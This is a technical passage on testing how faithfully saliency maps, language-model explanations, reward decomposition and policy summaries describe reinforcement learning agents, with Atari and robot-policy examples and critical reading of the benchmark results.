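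Most of the methods passed, but the blur method depended little on the output layer, which directly determines the agent's action. Huber and colleagues tried painting black circles instead of blurring, which made almost no difference. They then replaced the squared changes over all actions with the change for the chosen action, and the maps depended on that layer much more strongly, so the problem was in the formula. This is probably because a large change inside the network moves many of the outputs whatever the final weights are, so the squared changes add up to a similar total.

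LIME's maps also stayed similar on the measure of edges. Huber and colleagues attributed this to the superpixels, whose outlines are the same whichever network LIME explains. An evaluator using only that measure might have rejected LIME for the wrong reason.

Passing the sanity check shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Revealing the most important pixels first

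The insertion metric tests how well a saliency map ranks pixels by importance. It starts from a ruined image and restores the original a few pixels at a time, from most to least important according to the map. If the ranking is right, the network's original output should return quickly. The score is the area under the curve of output against the share of pixels restored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) equivalently defines it as a weighted average of the outputs during restoration.

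Suppose the output is 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are visible. The area under this curve is 0.25 × (0/2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1/2) = 0.70. A map that ranked the important pixels last might produce 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for an area of 0.325.

The deletion metric instead removes the most important pixels first, and a smaller area under the curve is better. In the original versions, insertion starts from a blurred image while deletion sets pixels to zero, so a map can do well on one metric and badly on the other just because they use different replacements.

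Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they thought deletion was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. An agent has no single number for its confidence in an action, and a Q-value also reflects how good the situation is. They therefore ran the test once with the Q-value, to measure the state's value, and once with the advantage, to measure the action's. They ran both tests with two kinds of ruined screen, one black and one filled with random noise, making four versions.

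### Five methods on four Atari games

The benchmark tested occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*, using 1,000 states from each game. The agents were deep Q-networks, an early design that plays *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* very well and the other two games badly. At each step, the test uncovered 84 pixels, or about 1.2% of the screen.

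The table shows the average areas for *Ms. Pac-Man*, where higher is better. It leaves out LIME and includes two extra runs in which Huber and colleagues changed how occlusion and SARFA hide pixels.

| Map | Q-value, black screen | Q-value, noise screen | Advantage, black screen | Advantage, noise screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
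| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA is best for action-values, and that occlusion and RISE are better suited to state-values. This fits the design of SARFA's formula, which ignores changes that affect every action alike. In the maps they looked at, SARFA never highlighted the on-screen score, while all the other methods regularly did. The score reflects how well the game is going but is of little use in choosing where to move.

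The conclusion doesn't hold for every game. With black screens, SARFA had the highest advantage score in three of the four games, but a version of LIME scored highest in *Breakout*. Occlusion had the highest Q-value score in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, but versions of LIME scored higher in the other two.

The choice of colour mattered at least as much as the choice of method. For Q-values in *Ms. Pac-Man*, occlusion with black was the best map in the table on black screens and the worst on noise screens. Occlusion with grey was the reverse. SARFA with blur also did well on noise and poorly on black, even though blurring is supposed to make a map less dependent on any particular colour.

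In the main comparison, random maps had the highest advantage scores on noise screens in *Frostbite* and *Space Invaders*. Their lead was only 0.02 in each game, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, which suggests that no method did better than chance. In the extra runs, SARFA with blur reached 0.73 in *Frostbite*, compared with 0.40 for random maps. The gap was smaller in *Space Invaders*, where occlusion with grey reached 1.04, compared with 0.89 for random maps.

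### What the benchmark says about the metric

A screen that is mostly black or mostly noise is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its outputs there may mean little. Some of the agents gave the fully ruined screen a higher value than the real one. A poor insertion score can therefore come from a bad map, from an agent that behaves strangely on ruined screens, or from a mismatch between the damage used to make the map and the damage used in the test. Occlusion with black measures what happens when pixels turn black, so it has an advantage in a test that starts from a black screen. That advantage is not evidence that its maps show what drives the agent in normal play.

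High scores can also be misleading. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 3.08 means that partly restored screens received, on average, about three times the Q-value of the complete screen. The metric is supposed to reward a quick return to the original output, but here the best score went to a map whose partly restored screens raised the Q-value far above the original. This is less of a problem for a classifier, whose confidence can't rise above 100%.

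Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose the ones that did best on the insertion metric itself, using 10 states. This is fairer than adjusting the settings until the maps look nice, but it makes the scores better than they would be on an independent test. They also limited each map to three seconds of computing, which ruled out the top-scoring settings for every method, so the benchmark compares fast versions.

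Newer work on image classifiers faces the same choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the hidden patches and their replacement among the decisions that can sway the result. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes it harder for a method to score well because of one favourable colour, but it can hide disagreement between the replacements. For Q-values in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the two versions of occlusion would average 1.81 and 1.65 over black and noise. Both averages look respectable, but each version did worse than a random map on one of the two screens, so it is better to report the score for each replacement separately.

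Both kinds of test are also worth running. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses weight randomisation as well as insertion and deletion, because a method can score well on insertion and deletion even if it depends little on the model.

### Newer agents and robots

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Atari and added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, over a fixed set of 50 screens. They repeated this throughout training. Because the screens stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the network's weights, which makes the procedure a mild form of sanity check. Their main method passes the output backwards through the network instead of hiding pixels. Three other methods, one of them a perturbation method, reproduced the main patterns. This agreement is reassuring,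 though the methods could share a bias. Beylier and colleagues also checked the maps against how the agents played in altered games.

Many recent tests use robot policies called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, adapted the idea behind RISE to one of these, π0.5. They blurred random parts of the image, measured the squared change in the robot's action and added it to the score of every blurred part. To test the maps, they altered irrelevant parts of the scene and checked whether the map changed most when the action did. The correlation between the two changes was 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for the model's attention weights. The test somewhat favours their method because the method builds its maps from changes in the action.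 The method is slow, taking 5.18 seconds per map with 100 masks, while the policy takes 0.079 seconds to choose an action.

Attention maps take much less computation, but where a model attends isn't a reliable guide to what its performance depends on. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the peak of OpenVLA's attention fell on the robot or a task object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. But replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Part of the gap may be that π0.5 succeeded more often to begin with. Hiding the robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 points, more than replacing the target object did, which its attention map alone could not have established.

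*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores saliency maps for robots that follow directions through a building. The score is the fall in the logarithm of the chosen action's probability from hiding the highlighted regions, minus the average fall from hiding random regions. The subtraction removes some of the effect that hiding any region would have. If hiding the highlighted regions cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and hiding random ones cuts it to 0.6, the score is 0.693 − 0.288 = 0.405.

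On one set of routes, their method scored 31.98%, while Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, scored 17.66%. On another set, the scores were almost equal, at 28.46% and 27.83%. Their method still has a clear lead there in the overall score, because that score also rewards maps for overlapping with objects relevant to the instruction. This overlap measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a robot ignores the television it has been told to stop at, a faithful map should not highlight the television.

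All of these tests measure effects on the next action, but a small change in an action can make the task fail later, and a large one may not matter. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore reruns the robot to the end of its task. It scores whole inputs, such as the wrist camera or the instruction, rather than image regions, and does so for each phase of the task. In its deletion test on 30 simulated tasks, a higher score means that removing the top-ranked inputs caused more failures. Ranking inputs by their effect on final success scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for ranking them by the immediate change in the action and 0.278 for a random ranking.

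Kim and Park also repeated the ranking using an average image, grey, blur and noise as replacements. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. This is more encouraging than the Atari results, but ranking a couple of dozen large blocks is easier than ranking thousands of pixels. The deletion test used only the average image, which also produced the main rankings.

Using several cameras creates another difficulty for methods that hide parts of the input. *ActGaze* (2026) points out that other regions or camera views may make up for a hidden one. If two cameras both show a cup, hiding it from only one may not change the agent's output, so a map made by hiding one region at a time could score the cup at zero in both views. Hiding random combinations of regions helps, because some combinations will hide the cup from both cameras.

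Researchers still have no agreed test for these maps. Zhang et al., Yao et al. and Kim et al. each measured faithfulness differently and compared against different methods, and none included SARFA or the Atari blur method, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. The Atari results also don't show which method to choose for a robot. An evaluator has to test the map on the policy being explained, compare it with random maps, and use more than one way of hiding parts of the input.

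## Testing claims about an agent by changing its situation

People can misinterpret even an accurate saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers check their interpretations. In a set of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and those 11 made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour, but only 3 claims came with further experiments.

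A check can be simple. In one of the three, maps suggested that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pill next to a path it had followed in training. The agent kept to its usual path and did not eat the pill.

### Writing a claim that can fail

Some of the 46 claims were too vague to test. One described a diver in the game *Seaquest* as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what experiment could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. A testable version might be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies in the same position.

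They recommend writing every claim in the same form:

concept X is salient → the agent has learned representation R → this results in behaviour B

At the *Ms. Pac-Man* junction, for example, someone might see that the dangerous ghost on the right is salient and claim that the agent goes left because it has learned to recognise blocked corridors. If so, the agent should stop preferring left when the ghost is removed. With the rewards in that example, removing the ghost would raise the Q-value of going right from −8 to 1, but going left would still be worth 20.7. An agent with accurate Q-values would still go left, so the claim would fail. A map that adds up the changes for every action could still correctly highlight the ghost, because the ghost affects the value of going right.

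### Three kinds of edit

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change. The game state is the program's record of where everything is, which it uses to draw the screen.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blur the ghost |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirror the whole maze |
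| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Move Pac-Man to another junction |

Most saliency methods use distortions, which can produce screens that would never appear in the game. Fat-hand edits are hard to interpret because they accidentally change something relevant besides the intended target. For example, if Pac-Man behaves differently at another junction, the cause could be the ghost, the pills or the shape of the maze.

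The same edit can belong to different categories for different claims. Mirroring the maze preserves the fact that a ghost blocks one corridor, but not the fact that the ghost is on the right.

Atrey and colleagues edited game states with Toybox, which Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built for this kind of experiment. It contains new versions of three Atari games, *Breakout*, *Amidar* and *Space Invaders*, in which a researcher can pause play, change the game's state and let the agent continue. The standard Atari test suite did not allow this.

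### The tunnel in Breakout

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and break many of them quickly. Atrey and colleagues had a saliency map in which the tunnel was bright. This was consistent with a popular claim that the agent has learned to recognise a partly complete tunnel and aims the ball at it.

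If so, they reasoned, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. It didn't hold under mirroring either.

These results rule out that the tunnel was bright simply because it was a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency and not where the ball went, so the agent could still be aiming at tunnels, or at tunnels in certain places.

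Tosch and colleagues had run a more direct test on another *Breakout* agent. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that breaking the brick would complete a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to break it. The agent was very quick in one central column, a little slower in the column to its left and in part of the upper left, and about equally slow everywhere else. When they watched it play, it hit the ball to the same places whatever the bricks looked like. This is much better evidence against deliberate tunnelling, at least for that agent.

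### The score in Amidar

In *Amidar*, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player has to cover every path on a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game always runs the same way, so the agent might have been using the score to track its position along a memorised route.

They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. For each change, they calculated how much the reward and the saliency of the score differed from their values in the unaltered game, then correlated the two differences. The table gives the results for saliency maps made by masking objects.

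| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Changes to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Stays at one number | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

All four changes altered the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The saliency map therefore gave little indication of how well the agent would play.

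The text of the paper calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but the full results show that only the one for the fixed score is. The significant correlations still give little support to the maps, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The p-values also seem to have been calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent, which overstates the significance of the correlations. After an agent died, Atrey and colleagues kept its last reward and set the saliency to zero, which could create some correlation by itself.

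The map was right that the score mattered to the agent, because changing the score changed how the agent played. How the agent used the score is still unknown. It may have memorised a route, or unfamiliar numbers may simply have disrupted the network. A sharper test would be to display the score from a later point in a normal game and see whether the agent makes the moves it normally makes at that point.

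### Enemies in Amidar

The third claim was that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it has learned to identify them. While watching, Atrey and colleagues had thought that enemies close to the player looked brighter. They measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and concluded that the two were not correlated.

The reported figures are less clear. With object masking, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak but statistically significant for two of the five enemies, in opposite directions (−0.275 and 0.119). With the blur method, all five correlations were significant, ranging from −0.191 to −0.320, so closer enemies tended to be slightly brighter.

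An enemy's distance from the player could vary with other things during normal play, such as how far the game had progressed, so they also moved salient enemies closer to the player and further away. With object masking, the correlations between distance and saliency were then between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. With the blur method, one of the five correlations was still significant, at −0.126. This rules out distance as a major cause of saliency in these maps, but it doesn't show whether the agent avoids enemies, because they didn't measure avoidance.

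Tosch and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to avoid enemies in *Amidar*. The enemies seem to follow fixed loops, so the researchers made versions in which they moved diagonally, turned at random or chased the player. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it used up its jumps, which let the player get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agent had memorised the enemies' paths and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies.

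That comparison has a problem, though, because an enemy on a fixed loop jumps back to its usual place when a researcher moves it, as Tosch and colleagues note. The agent therefore faced nearby enemies only in the other versions, and may have died partly because those versions were harder.

### Making the game easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making games easier. If an agent does worse at an easier game, difficulty can't be the reason. They edit the game's memory, for example to stop all the cars in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road.

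One of Blüml and colleagues' examples is *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use that paddle to judge the ball's height. Saliency maps for *Pong* agents highlight the ball and both paddles, but they can't show what the agent uses the computer's paddle for, so a viewer would naturally think that the agent was following the ball. Their version of the game keeps the computer's paddle still while the ball approaches the agent. This would hardly trouble a person, but an agent that relies on the paddle loses its cue to the ball's height.

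About 130 people also practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one, and fell more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The people all played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, but it can't explain why the agents got worse.

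A drop like this shows that the agent relied on something the edit changed. We can tell what caused the drop only if the edit was narrow, as in *Pong*.

### Is a map that changes a bad map?

Atrey and colleagues expected saliency to stay the same when they moved a scene without changing its meaning. Moving the scene is a fair test of the claim about tunnels but not of the saliency map, because a network may treat the left and right of the screen differently.

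Suppose a researcher mirrors the *Ms. Pac-Man* junction so that the power pill is on the right. The agent valued going left at 20.7 in the original but values going right at only 12 in the mirrored version, perhaps because it rarely saw such junctions in training. If hiding the pill cuts the value to 5 in both versions, the pill's saliency falls from 15.7 to 7. The saliency map is faithful, because the pill contributes less to this agent's estimate when it is on the right. This difference refutes the claim that the agent treats both sides alike.

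Anyone using this test to judge a map should therefore also record the agent's outputs. If the map changes a lot while the agent's values and later behaviour stay the same, there is reason to doubt the map.

### Having a language model test its own explanation

Testing claims by hand is slow. Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX) automates it for written explanations of an agent. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, designed it because language models can turn unreliable results from explanation tools into fluent and convincing text. It works as follows:

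1. A language model receives a question about the agent, such as why it makes a pickaxe and not a sword. It can call four tools, including SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to the decision.
2. It drafts an answer from the results.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and lists the evidence for each.
4. It tests the doubtful claims, using up to three tool calls for each. Only two tools are available here: one edits the state, and the other searches for an edit that changes the agent's action. Both run the agent itself to get their results.
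5. It labels each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive, and writes the final answer. It removes or rewrites refuted claims, and leaves out inconclusive ones or states them with caution.

Suppose the draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The language model can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted. That conclusion may be wrong, because the test depends on correctly predicting what the agent would do without the iron, and an agent that planned to look for iron later would also make the pickaxe.

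Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, using a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They trained three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one loses reward for attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain these agents, since they can have different reasons for the same action. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question.

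To score an explanation, a second language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state and the action the agent should then take. The benchmark makes each edit and runs the agent. If the agent takes the predicted action in two of the five cases, the explanation scores 0.4 for faithfulness. The same language model also rates how informative and fluent the explanation is.

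| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results from several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection in place of the tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The plain language model's explanations were almost perfectly fluent but the least faithful. A reader could not have told from the writing that they were less faithful to the agent than FAX's.

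Asking the language model to reflect on its draft didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from just rewriting the answer. It might come partly from having more information about the agent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a method that makes the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims.

Some of the improvement may also come from leakage. FAX can report the result of an edit in its final answer, and the evaluator can then propose the same edit and copy the result as its prediction. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to copied predictions, but they don't describe doing this for the game.

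That experiment also shows why the choice of benchmark matters. It used three well-known datasets, on which random explanations would score about 0.5. The plain language model scored 0.74 and FAX 0.70, probably because the language model already knew which features usually predict the outcome. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71. The plain model's score fell to 0.60 according to their results table, or 0.68 according to their text.

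### Precision and coverage

The score of 0.46 is the share of the evaluator's predictions that came true, not the share of statements in FAX's explanations that were true. The evaluator wrote different predictions for each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) separates two qualities that matter here. Precision is how often the predictions people draw from an explanation are right. Generality, or coverage, is how widely the explanation applies beyond the original case. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) calculates generality from the changed inputs for which the explanation helps someone predict the output:

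generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those inputs

In an invented example, an evaluator tests two explanations of a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent. The first is that the agent goes left when a power pill is just to its left. The evaluator writes five similar tests, with an average similarity of 0.9, and all five predictions are right, so precision is 1 and generality is 0.1. The second is that the agent seeks power pills when ghosts are near and otherwise clears normal pills. The evaluator writes five varied tests, with an average similarity of 0.3, and three predictions are right, so precision is 0.6 and generality is 0.7. The second explanation is probably more useful to someone who wants to understand the agent, but the first would get a higher faithfulness score.

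Kim and colleagues' faithfulness score measures only precision. They suggest reading it alongside informativeness, but a language model judges informativeness, and every method that produced prose scored at least 0.84 on it.

It would be fairer to compare explanations by asking the same questions about each one. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) does this for AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated cars. In AXIS, a language model uses the driving simulator to try changes, such as removing a car or making it turn, and writes an explanation based on what happens. To test each explanation, another language model picks the explained car's goal and next action from four options each.

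Fixed questions also allow a baseline with no explanation, which Kim and colleagues' score can't have because without an explanation there would be no claims to test. In this baseline, the evaluator got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right. With AXIS explanations written by GPT-4.1, it got 73% of both. With those written by DeepSeek-R1, it got 50% of both, so they didn't help. The standard errors for the explained cases were about 10 percentage points, so even the improvement with GPT-4.1 is uncertain. However, a fixed question may be about something that a good explanation didn't cover.

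### Who writes the tests, and whether the edits make sense

In CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, running the agent shows whether a prediction is right, but a language model still chooses what to predict. It may misread the explanation or rely on its own knowledge of the game. When Kim and colleagues replaced this model with a smaller one from the same family, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. FAX still scored highest, but its lead over the raw tool results shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. No people took part, so the benchmark doesn't show whether FAX helps people predict what an agent will do.

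Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, use templates instead of a language model to write test questions, such as which action is best or whether a state is a dead end. Their seven environments are small enough for a program called a model checker to calculate the exact chance of success from every state, so they can compare language models' answers with exact ones. Three models scored 0.85, 0.70 and 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51.

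These questions are about the best play, not about what a particular agent does. A language model could answer all of them correctly and still give a false explanation of an agent that plays badly. Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails them can't produce faithful explanations of any agent in that environment. That seems too strong for a system like FAX, which can run the agent to see what it does. Gross and Spieker add that a model checker could analyse a specific policy in the same way, which would test an explanation more directly.

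Edits can also produce situations that could not occur in the game. FAX changes the agent's input, a list of 104 features, rather than the game itself. The list includes both the player's inventory and a record of achievements, so a language model could add an iron pickaxe without adding the achievement for making one. The agent's action would then show how the network responds to that input, but it would be poor evidence of how the agent plays. Kim and colleagues recommend treating tests with impossible states as inconclusive, but the language model has to notice that a state is impossible. It would be safer to edit the game itself, as ToyBox allows, and to use only combinations of values that have occurred in real play.

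## Explaining an agent's preferences, strategy and alternatives

Researchers have built explanations that show what an agent expects to gain from an action, how it usually plays or what would make it choose differently, none of which a saliency map can show. Each kind of explanation can be wrong in a different way, so each needs its own technical check.

### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

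In reward decomposition, the predictions for the separate types of reward add up to the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

Septon and colleagues applied it to a driving simulation and *Ms. Pac-Man*. One of their cars earned 8 points for being in the rightmost lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. The table compares two of that car's actions, using invented Q-values.

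| Reward type | Move right | Speed up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-most lane | 40 | 28 | +12 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Speeding up | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| **Total** | **52** | **43** | **+9** |

The last column shows what the car gives up by moving right. With only three types of reward, a bar chart of that column is easy to read, but some agents have many more, such as one for the game *Dota 2* with over ten. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore shorten the list in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 7, and take its advantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds that sum. The advantage for the right-most lane is 12, which already exceeds 7, so the short explanation leaves out changing lanes. A similar rule picks which disadvantages to mention, here the lost reward for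 speed.

The chart can only show the types of reward that the designers separated. Septon and colleagues' cars also lost 3 points for crashing, but this penalty was not a separate type, so the bars could not show how much the risk of a crash affected a decision.

### What has to change in training

An ordinary agent can't produce these bars, because it only receives the total reward. The environment has to report each type of reward separately, and the network needs a separate set of outputs for each type. Septon and colleagues used the same image-processing layers for all types. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained a separate network for each of six types.

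The choice of learning rule also matters. A Q-value includes rewards that come after the next action, so each part's value depends on an assumption about that action. Suppose the next state offers a choice between treasure worth 15 and gold worth 10, and taking either ends the game. The table shows what three learning rules would predict for that state, ignoring discounting. In the last row, the agent explores by acting at random 10% of the time.

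| Rule | Assumed next action | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for each type separately | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| drQ | The one with the highest total | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| drSARSA | The one taken in training, even if random | 14.25 | 0.5 | 14.75 |

HRA's total of 25 is impossible because the agent can't take both. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the consequences in a small grid world, where their HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. For every action except taking the treasure, it predicted that it would get some gold as well.

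drQ's parts provably converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but drQ's values were nearly correct in a grid world experiment that used simple networks. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the bars in their explanations may add up to more reward than any way of playing could earn.

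The drSARSA rule has a subtler problem. When Anderson and colleagues used it for an agent in a simple strategy game, the bars showed large penalties for harming friendly units even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, but its estimates still included the attacks it had made while exploring at random.

### Checking the bars against what happens

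Anderson and colleagues' bars accurately showed the numbers the agent used to choose its actions, but they were wrong as forecasts of future rewards. An evaluator can check such forecasts by starting the agent in the same state many times, making it take the action in question, letting it continue playing, and averaging the total discounted reward of each type. The averages should match the bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the correct values exactly in their grid world, where the average error was close to zero for drQ and drSARSA and large for HRA.

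An easier check is to look for values with an impossible sign. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, their HRA agent had huge positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's weights. The optimiser had pushed some early estimates slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error.

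Accurate bars can reveal a badly designed reward. The *Lunar Lander* agents trained with the other two rules landed safely, but their decisions depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, such as points for being near the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected those decisions, even close to the ground.

Anderson and colleagues made a saliency map for every bar to find out what on the screen led to each prediction. For each map, they changed a property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured the effect on that map's bar alone.

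If retraining the agent is impossible, a separate network can learn the forecasts afterwards. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues train one network to predict a fixed agent's future reward and another to predict its future safety violations. They report an error of less than 33.5% in estimating risk, which is large for someone deciding whether to intervene. A high risk score also can't establish that the agent took the risk into account, because the second network would produce a score even if the agent chose its actions without estimating risk.

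### Splitting a Q-value by time

A forecast of future rewards splits the Q-value by when each reward arrives. At the *Ms. Pac-Man* junction, the Q-value of 20.7 for going left would split into 0 now, 4.5 one step later and 16.2 the step after that. Towers and colleagues used such a forecast to show people an agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps.

The network needs one output for each future step and one for all rewards beyond the last step. The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each of the others learns from the next state's output for one step sooner, multiplied by the discount factor. For example, the "two steps from now" forecast at the junction learns from the "one step from now" forecast in the corridor. Researchers have retrained existing Atari agents in this way with little effect on how well they play.

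An expected reward combines the size of a reward with its probability. An undiscounted forecast of 5 could mean a guaranteed power pill worth 5 or a one-in-four chance of a blue ghost worth 20. If all the rewards are the same size, dividing the forecast by that size gives the agent's estimate of the probability. The evaluator checks these forecasts in the same way as for reward types, but averages the rewards received at each step.

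### Finding similar training episodes

Another explanation is a recording of a similar situation from the agent's training. A program saves episodes during training, runs each saved screen through the agent's network, and keeps the output of one of the last layers as a description of the screen. When someone asks about a new screen, the program finds the saved screen with the closest description and plays what came next. Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because two *Ms. Pac-Man* screens can look almost identical even if the ghosts are edible in only one of them.

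To check a match, an evaluator can give the saved screen to the finished agent and see whether it chooses the same action with similar Q-values. The recording may still mislead, because it shows how the agent played at that point in training, when it may have been much worse. A match also doesn't prove that the agent learned its behaviour from that episode. Showing that would require retraining the agent without the episode.

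### Choosing clips of important moments

Policy summaries show the agent in action. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose clips by calculating how much is at stake in each state:

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

The junction scores 20.7 − (−8) = 28.7, while a stretch of empty maze where every move is worth about the same scores close to zero. Their algorithm works as follows, with the settings they used:

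1. Run the agent for 50 games and calculate the importance of each state as it comes up.
2. Add the state to the summary if there are fewer than five clips. If there are already five, add it only if it is more important than the least important of them, which it replaces.
3. Save 40 states as the clip, including the 10 that follow the chosen state.
4. Ignore roughly the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.

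The last step can make the algorithm miss the most important moment. Suppose a ghost is closing in and the importance rises from 15 to 40 over 30 steps, while the least important clip so far scores 14. The algorithm selects the state that scores 15, ends the clip 10 steps later and doesn't consider the peak of 40. An evaluator who has saved all the games can avoid this by finding the peaks first.

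The five most important states are often similar. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary. Suppose the summary has four escapes from ghosts, with importance scores of 25 to 28, and one power pill, with a score of 12. In the basic version, a new escape with a score of 26.5 would replace the power pill. In HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it can only replace the escape it most resembles, and only if that escape has a lower score.

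HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't always select varied enough states. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) used it in *RACCER* on an agent that has to shoot a dragon, and most of the states it picked were ones where the agent should shoot. They had to modify the method to include states with a wider range of Q-values.

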